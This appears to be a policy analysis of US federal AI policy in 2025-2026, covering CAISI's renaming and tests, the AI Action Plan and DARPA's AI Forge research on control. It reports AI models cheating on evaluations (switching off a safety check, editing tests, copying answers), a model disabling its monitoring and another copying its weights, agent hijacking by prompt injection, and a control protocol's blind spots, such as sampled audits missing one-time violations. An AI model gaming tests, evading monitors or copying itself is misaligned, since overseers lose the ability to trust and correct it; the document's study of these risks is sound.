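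The revocation ended section 4.2(c), a misuse provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it also left in place the emergency powers against foreign hackers on which that section partly rested. Those powers depended on the national emergency over hacking that Obama declared in 2015. When Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in March 2025, he wrote that this emergency "remains in effect" (his letter is printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025)).

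### A narrower definition of a dangerous model

Executive Order 14179 defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to an existing statute. In June 2026, Trump created a category of powerful models called "covered frontier models" and left officials to work out the details. According to the Congressional Research Service, a classified process will determine whether a system qualifies "based on its cyber capabilities".

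Trump's category therefore depends on hacking alone, whereas Biden's definition also covered CBRN weapons and evasion of human control. It may still cover some models likely to evade control, because an agent would need to be good at hacking to break out of its operator's network. But a model that deceived its overseers or could design a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

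### Guidance, promises and agreements

Companies had never been legally required to follow NIST's guidance, and the revocation did not change that, but it made the future of the work uncertain. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order. He was an outside observer, but a freeze would have been a natural response, since the revocation came with a review.

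NIST's later work follows the direction of its 2024 drafts. In November 2026 it asked for public comments on a new draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. "Uplift" usually means the extra help a model gives a person beyond what other tools provide, so it doesn't cover an agent that misbehaves unasked. In its 2024 guidelines on misuse, US AISI had asked developers to estimate uplift.

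The revocation left the company commitments of July 2023 in place. It may also have extended them, because they were to last until similar regulations came into force, and the BIS rule was the closest federal proposal to such regulations.

In September 2026 Trump obtained his own voluntary promise from six technology companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models during training as well as deployment, and to "prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems". The 2023 commitments covered a model's capacity to copy itself, whereas this wording covers what a model does. "Unintended access" fairly describes an agent that breaks into a competitor's server for a report on market prices. The accord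 is no more binding than the 2023 commitments, but it addresses autonomous misbehaviour more directly.

US AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, since they did not depend on the order either, though the evidence for this is indirect. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these built on "previously announced partnerships", which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the new administration's priorities. It does not name the earlier partners, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates. The renegotiated terms support testing in classified settings, and officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce that Biden's Commerce Department set up.

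### From safety institute to standards centre

Executive Order 14110 never named US AISI, so revoking the order did not close it. Its mission changed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Under Biden, the institute's purpose was safety. The Commerce Department based its May 2024 strategy on two principles, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that AI safety depends on science. In the department's new announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The department now wanted to measure and improve the "security" of AI systems. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This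 was an odd description of US AISI, which wrote voluntary guidelines and had no power to delay a release or censor anyone.

Much of the institute's job stayed the same. It remained the government's main point of contact for AI developers and still led the government's unclassified tests. Lutnick also kept the institute inside NIST and preserved the voluntary agreements and the help from the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security Departments.

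According to the announcement, CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The memorandum had listed the same three subjects in the same order, followed by a fourth, system autonomy. CAISI can still test for autonomy, because "such as" leaves the list open and nothing in the announcement forbids it. But whoever drafted the list probably had the earlier one at hand, and if so, the omission was deliberate.

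The word "demonstrable" suggests that autonomous misbehaviour was omitted for lack of evidence. NIST had used a similar argument in July 2024, when it limited its generative AI profile to risks with an empirical basis, but the argument was weaker by June 2025. By then, Apollo Research had reported o1's attempts to switch off its monitoring, and Anthropic had reported Claude Opus 4's attempts to copy its own weights. The researchers had provoked this behaviour, but they had demonstrated it, whereas NIST had reported that language models gave minimal help to would-be makers of biological weapons. If officials wanted demonstrable dangers, there was a reasonable case for listing autonomous misbehaviour.

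Lutnick gave more attention to foreign systems than to any other subject. CAISI would compare American models with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopted foreign AI, and look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". It would also represent American interests against what the department considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. Six months earlier, the institute had hosted other countries' safety institutes in San Francisco.

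The announcement comes closest to addressing autonomous misbehaviour in its item on backdoors, which are hidden flaws or instructions that somebody can trigger later. Suppose a city buys a foreign model to write software for its water system, and the model inserts weaknesses into the code whenever it recognises that the customer is American. The city did not ask for that and may never notice. To the city, this would look just like misalignment, but it is misuse because someone at the foreign developer planned it.

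To find such a backdoor, CAISI would have to give the model ordinary work and watch for harm that nobody requested. A tester would look for autonomous misbehaviour in the same way, so CAISI could learn a good deal about how to examine American models from testing foreign ones. However, the announcement assigns this work only for "adversaries' AI systems". For domestic models, it describes the work more generally as identifying "vulnerabilities and threats" and evaluating capabilities, so an American model that had acquired a harmful tendency by accident might never face the same test.

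NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's research consortium. It had set up the consortium in 2024 to help it develop measurements for AI safety, and membership grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium will have six working groups. One is on chemical and biological security, another is on the bias and limitations of generative tools, and the other four cover testing, measurement, documentation, and risks and impacts in general. No group is specifically about autonomous agents, though members could take them up in one of the general groups.

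CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning for now, and the order changes no statute. The centre's web page now uses the new term but still lists the three "demonstrable risks" of June 2025. It also links to a research post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, so NIST's staff have evidently done at least some work on models that break the rules of a task.

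### How much attention was there to lose?

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The Congressional Research Service was closer to Carvao's view in July 2026, when it described an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

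The revocation appears to have removed little policy on autonomous misbehaviour. The order had assigned nobody to work on AI evading human control, and its requirement to report tests for self-replication covered almost no existing models. NIST and US AISI had already narrowed their guidance while Biden was president.

Carvao's account is stronger on what the order might have led to. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included, among the principles that agencies had to follow, testing to ensure that AI systems "function as intended" as well as resist misuse. An official who wanted to study misaligned models could have pointed to that sentence, and BIS could have added questions about deception to its survey without anyone's permission. The timing also mattered. xAI released Grok-3, a model well above the reporting threshold,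 four weeks after the revocation, so the reporting duty ended just as it was about to produce its first substantial test results.

The clearest loss was testing for system autonomy, but the revocation does not explain it. The instruction to test came from the October 2024 memorandum, which was still formally in force when Lutnick announced CAISI's priorities. The memorandum had given the work to a single small institute, so the Commerce Department could drop the subject without repealing anything, by changing the institute's priorities in a press release.

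## Which risks does the July 2025 AI Action Plan tell agencies to evaluate?

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had called for in January. The plan gave the lead role in testing the most advanced models to CAISI, the new name the Commerce Department had given US AISI seven weeks earlier. A law firm's note to clients, McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. The plan's section on testing gives instructions only to agencies and sets no deadlines.

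That section warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose "novel national security risks" in areas such as cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons, "as well as novel security vulnerabilities". It recommends four actions:

- CAISI should test frontier models in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that know about CBRNE weapons and hacking.
- CAISI and the national security agencies should look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and should compare those systems with American ones.
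- NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions should build tests and keep them up to date.

The White House justified testing American models partly as a way to learn about foreign ones. It argued that because America leads, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This is a good reason to test for weapons and hacking risks, where the worry is what a hostile government could do with the technology. It applies less well to autonomous misbehaviour, because a model that breaks out of an American company's network endangers that company whether or not a rival builds one like it.

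### Autonomy drops off the list

The plan lists more weapons than the October 2024 memorandum, adding radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. But like Lutnick's announcement in June, it leaves out system autonomy. The memorandum was still formally in force, so for almost a year CAISI had two presidential documents, and only the older one listed autonomy.

"Novel security vulnerabilities" is the vaguest item on the new list. It probably refers to weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as backdoors, since the list already covers hacking.

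CAISI could still test for autonomy under the plan, since the named areas are again only examples and a model that evaded its developer's control would be a novel risk to national security. But CAISI would have to make that case itself, and the plan directs it towards agencies with expertise in other subjects. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House named the control of AI systems as a research priority.

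### Could the system itself cause the incident?

Three other passages deal with AI causing harm or being attacked. They differ in how far they could cover a system that acts on its own.

The biosecurity passage is about "malicious actors" who might use AI to make pathogens. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Biden's order had a similar requirement, but the plan calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". It also calls for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, presumably so that customers rejected by one supplier can't go to another.

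Screening would also give some protection against an AI agent. If a laboratory's AI purchasing agent ordered a dangerous sequence that nobody had requested, checking the sequence should catch the order, but checking only the customer might not, because the laboratory is a legitimate customer.

The AI Action Plan's passages on secure design mostly cover threats to AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data, and other "spurious or malicious inputs". The plan also recommends that systems in safety-critical uses be able to "detect performance shifts". This could reveal odd behaviour by an agent running a pumping station, whatever the cause. Detection would be less likely if the agent kept the water flowing but ignored a limit its operator had set.

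The plan's provisions on incident response are the ones that could most easily cover autonomous misbehaviour. The White House wanted agencies to prepare for the possibility that AI systems "fail" and disrupt critical services, which can happen without an attacker. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment that response teams use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, was to revise its manuals so that security chiefs consult CAISI and their agency's AI officers. These measures would help if an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, though "fail" suggests a breakdown more than an agent that competently does something it shouldn't.

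This passage led to guidance on autonomous misbehaviour. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced agents. The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

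This definition separates the break-ins described in the first section almost perfectly. It excludes the criminal's agent and the agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, but includes the agent that breaks into a competitor's server after its operator has told it to use public sources. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the definition can cover an act that the operator never specifically forbade.

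According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. NIST presented the practices as progress on the plan's recommendation. The plan deserves some credit for that, but the passage containing the recommendation doesn't mention agents that act without instruction, which NIST and its partners added. The practices mainly cover incidents during training and evaluation, so they largely exclude agents that customers are already using.

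### What CAISI tested

CAISI's published work since the plan includes five assessments of Chinese models and a study of cheating in tests. The Chinese models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (maker of GLM), and all are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Work | What CAISI measured | Would it show a model acting unasked? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Skill, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant, adoption | Only slanted answers |
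| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Skill, political slant, adoption | Only slanted answers |
| Cheating in agent tests (November 2025) | Illegitimate ways of passing three sets of tests | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Skill and cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Skill, hijacking, refusal of harmful requests | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Hacking | No |

For the first DeepSeek study, CAISI tested the three models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. These figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings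 and Risks*, in which Lutnick credits the plan for the study. NIST's summary gives no result on backdoors, although the plan had named them.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. These tests measured propensity, because the testers asked questions and recorded which views the models favoured without telling them to favour any. The cause is probably not misalignment, since a Chinese developer may well have wanted those answers. But the tests showed that CAISI could measure a model's tendencies as well as its skills.

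Most of its effort went into skill. To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A more capable model therefore has a better chance on every task, and CAISI picks the values that best fit all the results. It then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. In CAISI's April 2026 evaluation (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

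CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The lag looked closer to two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. Part of the difference came from tests CAISI had kept private, which is a good argument for having a government tester.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came closest to the old category of system autonomy. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks "when directed to do so", though the simulated network had no defenders. This test answers the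 memorandum's question of whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" only for a model acting on orders, and does not show whether K3 would attack anything without them.

### Hijacked agents

Agent hijacking is another name for prompt injection, in which an attacker's hidden instructions divert an agent. CAISI's staff were working on it before the plan and published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. NIST has since called agent hijacking a "key area of focus" for CAISI.

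In the September 2025 study, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers put the model in a mock office with email, a calendar and documents, planted the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and never hijacked it. An automated search for new attacks was more successful, although GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models.

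These tests measure resistance to misuse by outsiders, because an attacker plans the harm. CAISI could use the same mock office to study autonomous misbehaviour by removing the planted instructions and giving the agent access to something it isn't supposed to use. Nothing in the GLM-5.2 assessment suggests that CAISI did this.

### Models that cheat

CAISI's best evidence about behaviour that no one had asked for came from tests it had designed for other purposes. In late 2025 its staff built a tool that used a language model to search old records of agent tests for cheating, and they then checked the successful cases by hand.

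In one hacking exercise, GPT-5 was supposed to find a secret code by breaking into a system. It searched the internet for somebody else's solution and submitted the code it found there. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program in which a safety check was failing, and it switched off the check. GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

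Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. NIST reports it in 4.8% of records for the exercises on known software flaws, and in 0.3% or less for the other categories. It treats these figures as minimums because the tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on one set of hacking exercises tried to guess the secret code at least once. Five models edited the tests for their own code, but this did not help them because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

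No one told the models to do any of this, so the study measures propensity. Some of the cases are weak evidence of misbehaviour, though. Guessing a code is hardly sinister, and CAISI had given the coding agents internet access to install software. It now advises testers to set clearer rules, which suggests that some of the agents' instructions didn't make clear what was off limits. Switching off a safety check is stronger evidence, because anyone who reports a failing check wants the fault repaired.

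CAISI described cheating as a measurement problem. If a model looks up the answer, its score overstates its skill, and comparisons between American and Chinese models become less reliable. CAISI's recommended remedies therefore include reading the records and closing the loopholes. To measure how often models break rules, an evaluator would instead leave a few loopholes open, forbid their use and count the violations. UK AISI has done something closer to this. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, it set clear rules for hacking exercises, and all five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around them.

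CAISI's staff suggest that models may have learned "reward hacking", or earning a high score without doing the intended task, during training. Rewarding a stand-in for the real goal is one of the standard explanations of misalignment, so the study was evidence about misalignment even though CAISI did not present it that way.

### Agent standards and company agreements

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, and several groups used their responses to raise autonomous misbehaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2026) brought up human control over agents. Apollo Research warned that agents might cause a loss of control and asked CAISI to speed up research on tests for misalignment and scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which is one problem Apollo wanted researchers to solve.

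The concern extended beyond groups that had long worried about AI safety. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published a brief on agent security that lists "AI Agent Misbehaviors" alongside poisoned models and hijacking. The institute attributes these misbehaviors to a lack of technical methods to "guarantee reliable behavior" and wants the problem solved so that federal agencies will feel able to use agents.

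NIST has also begun an initiative on standards for agents. In a one-line description in its list of CAISI news, NIST promises agents that people will adopt with confidence and that "can function securely on behalf of its users". An agent that exceeded its instructions would not meet that standard in any ordinary sense, but the description does not commit NIST to any particular test.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give CAISI access to models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model is capable of. This is the right way to estimate how much a determined criminal could get out of the model, but a poor way to learn how the finished product behaves, because a version without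 its safeguards may act differently. NIST does not describe the individual tests, and some may have looked for conduct that nobody asked for.

### Supporters and critics

Lutnick called the DeepSeek study "groundbreaking" and thought it proved that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Companies have defended CAISI for their own reasons. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that OpenAI talked to officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

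The plan put part of NIST in charge of testing frontier models. But FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that the day after the plan appeared, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for existential risks. He said the agency should go "back to basics" by writing standards that industry could use for its own tests.

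The two positions are compatible if Kratsios objected only to tests for science-fiction catastrophes. His complaint does not describe the tests US AISI had published, which covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards. But if officials count any test for a model escaping control as "x-risk", his remarks would discourage the kind of test that the plan does not name.

Critics outside government have mostly complained about CAISI's priorities or its weakness. Before the plan came out, Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that the centre's new mission served technology companies at the expense of academics and civil society, and that bias and discrimination had received too little attention even under Biden. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* praises the staff but argues that they lack money and authority. UK AISI has almost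 six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, though this comparison may be a little unfair because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings.

The administration has also undercut its own plan. The plan prioritized recruiting leading AI researchers, but in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over at CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, according to the Hindustan Times, officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements. The assessments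 of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the halt either was short or did not apply to Chinese models.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, has a more technical criticism. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary of other reporting, he pointed out that older methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked a flight. Such a test would pass an agent that booked the flight with a stolen credit card. CAISI's tool for finding cheats partly addresses this problem because it examines the steps an agent took as well as the result. It could also search the same records for other kinds of unrequested harm.

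## Why does the AI Action Plan fund research on interpretability and control?

The AI Action Plan calls for research that could help explain and stop autonomous misbehaviour, although it does not list autonomy among the risks that CAISI should test for. The White House put the research recommendation among its proposals for private-sector innovation, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

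The Action Plan's passage on this research begins with an admission that nobody fully understands the most advanced AI systems. Developers know in general terms how a language model works, but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* summarises the White House's concern as being that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work. The passage does not mention deception or loss of control.

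It recommends three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, should lead a programme on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine.
- The government's next national plan for AI research should make the three subjects a priority.
- Several agencies should work with universities on a hackathon, where academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security weaknesses.

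The White House attached no sums or deadlines to any of them.

### What the three terms mean

Interpretability researchers try to make an AI system's behaviour understandable, often by examining what happens inside the model. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model started bringing the bridge into unrelated answers, which showed that the pattern affected the model's behaviour. Better tools of this kind might let an investigator tell whether an agent that raided a competitor's server had misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them.

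Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. Hijacked agents are a more recent example of a robustness failure. Robustness research is mostly about misuse by outsiders, so only part of the programme the White House wanted deals with autonomous misbehaviour.

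"Control" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. To an engineer, a control system keeps a machine doing what its operator wants, as an autopilot keeps a plane on course. Many AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for precautions meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, a California nonprofit, tested such precautions with GPT-4 as the untrusted model. GPT-4 wrote computer programs, a weaker model that the researchers trusted looked for sabotage in them, and people checked a small number of the most suspicious ones. To see whether these precautions would hold, the researchers told GPT-4 to try to sneak flaws past them.

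### A dependable product or a model that resists?

The White House did not define "control", but its reasoning fits the engineer's meaning, making a system behave reliably, better than it fits restraining a system that resists people. It wanted systems that the armed forces could rely on, and a system can be unreliable without resisting anyone. "Use control" in the hackathon proposal could even mean control over who uses a system and for what.

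DARPA had to be more specific when it set up the programme, AI Forge. Its guide for universities, *AI Forge* (2026), puts control under the title "Ensuring Reliable Performance" and defines it as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This part of the guide is still about making a dependable product.

But the research problems that follow go well beyond dependability. The first covers the two usual causes of misalignment, flawed rewards and wrongly learned lessons. DARPA wants models that recognise when they can't handle a situation and stop to ask for guidance. It also wants better sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. It says designers should start by "assuming that the agent it contains may not be inherently trustworthy", and the first reason it gives is that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA also asks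 for ways to correct an agent while it is running, for instance by taking away its tools, and for tests for deception that work even when the agent realises it is being tested.

DARPA based the guide partly on conversations with the people who wrote the plan, who may therefore have had resistant models in mind too. The guide also drew on a January 2026 workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discussed the problems.

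The two meanings call for different precautions. Suppose an army agent orders spare parts, and it would take too long for an officer to approve every order beforehand. One option DARPA mentions is statistical auditing, or checking a sample of the agent's actions. If auditors check a random 2% of orders and the agent has a fault that spoils 50 of them, the chance of finding at least one bad order is

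1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the agent places only one improper order, the chance that an audit catches it is 2%. Auditing is therefore reasonably good at finding a persistent fault but poor at catching an agent that breaks its limits once, when it matters. To guard against such one-time violations, DARPA suggests requiring advance approval for the highest-stakes actions. In its guide, DARPA also asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures.

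### Misbehaviour as a defect in a purchase

The reliability argument predates the plan. In September 2024, BIS justified its proposed reporting rule partly by warning that unpredictable models could cause accidents in military products. Six weeks before the plan came out, Kraprayoon (2025) argued more broadly in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that businesses and the government need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure. He proposed research on "emergent AI behaviors" and on preparing for a world with many advanced agents.

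In 2026, DARPA applied the argument to systems that make decisions with "life-or-death consequences" and act too fast for people to supervise in the usual way. The programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, states the hypothesis that this research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Erwin Gianchandani, who is responsible for technology partnerships at NSF, likewise said in the agency's announcement that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The same month, Trump's national security memorandum required that any AI national security agencies adopt be steerable and controllable.

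Officials in both administrations thus treated an AI system that does something nobody asked for as a defective product, and the government as its customer. This approach is practical because officials who disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control can still agree that a logistics agent should not order things without being told to. The Pentagon also has money to spend on making its equipment work.

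The drawback is that a customer's main remedy is to refuse the product. Refusal offers no protection against a model that breaks out of its developer's network before anyone has bought it, or against one that the government never intends to buy.

DARPA's guide partly avoids this limit. It discusses how faults can spread from one system to the next when AI agents write code or produce training data for other models. It also warns that an automated scientist might show "rogue behavior" and cause physical or digital harm, so researchers need sandboxes that restrict what it can do. These problems could arise inside an AI company as easily as in the armed forces, although DARPA presents the whole programme as serving national security.

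### From priorities to grants

The White House first followed up on the passage in a memorandum of 23 September 2025, two months after the plan. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), co-written by White House budget director Russell Vought, set out which research agencies should favour in the budget year starting in October 2026. Its AI priorities included "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", as well as robustness against attacks. Such a memorandum guides agencies' budget requests, but McKenzie and Zhang (2025) noted in *FYI science policy briefs* that it would "not directly influence federal spending".

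The next year's memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, July 2026), no longer mentioned interpretability, controllability or adversarial robustness. Its main priority for AI was the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought wanted to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

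That could be a reason to leave interpretability and control to the companies, which fund work on both. But when DARPA announced AI Forge the month before, it argued that private industry leaves many national security problems underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. If DARPA is right, this research fits the memorandum, in which Kratsios and Vought told agencies to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to do by itself.

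They also called for laboratories in which AI systems propose hypotheses, run the experiments and decide what to try next. DARPA wants to be able to contain such automated scientists. AI Forge might supply the necessary safeguards, but the memorandum contains no request for agencies to fund any.

There is little sign of progress on two of the plan's three recommendations. The White House does not appear to have published the new national AI research plan, and the July 2026 memorandum does not mention one. The hackathon does not seem to have taken place. DARPA has included hackathons in a separate programme called CLARA, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to build more dependable systems. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, these hackathons test how well the research teams'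 systems perform and work together, a narrower purpose than the White House proposed.

DARPA and NSF announced DARPA's main programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, ten months after the plan. Its 15 research problems were divided equally among interpretability, control and robustness. In the first call for information, DARPA suggested projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and nearly 130 universities responded. The first round of funding capped project budgets at $1.5 million for 12 months, excluding computing costs, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Each university could submit only one proposal per round, on one problem, and new rounds were to follow about every six months.

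The clearest figure for the whole AI Forge programme is $40 million. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, listed that amount in October 2026 when it announced an agreement with NSF, as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reports. If all of that went to projects at the first round's cap, it would pay for 26 of them, spread over at least three subjects. In the same announcement, the department dedicated $200 million to Programmable Cloud Labs, automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. The department therefore plans to spend five times as much on these labs as on AI Forge, though the comparison is rough because the two programmes have different purposes and may run for different lengths of time.

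AI Forge is so new that it has produced little so far. On 26 August 2026, its website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Awards last 12 months, so no project could complete its full term before late August 2027.

The research agenda has moved closer to what safety researchers mean by control. By November 2026 DARPA had issued a second set of problems, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists. The section on control now covers whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as the agents' abilities grow. Its problems include controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own, and enforcing the limits that an agent's operators have authorised. DARPA also added a fourth subject, assurance, which covers the evidence people need to keep trusting a system as conditions change.

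The wider budget is less encouraging, because the White House asked Congress for large cuts to NSF, NIST and other science agencies in its 2026 budget. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, a report by the engineering society ASME, says that Congress largely preserved core research funding in January 2026, and that the administration then proposed cuts again for 2027, some of them deeper. An agency can protect a favoured programme while shrinking overall, but NSF has to support AI Forge from a budget that the White House keeps trying to reduce, and CAISI was already a small partner.

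CAISI's leadership is also uncertain. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where Kratsios would be one of their two supervisors.

### Is research money enough?

Some groups that want more government work on AI safety were enthusiastic about the passage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* placed it "at the heart" of the document and described it as a call for "major investment". The Federation of American Scientists, which had published Kraprayoon's proposal, welcomed the plan's research agenda as ambitious and far-reaching. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called the resulting programme a crucial step (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*).

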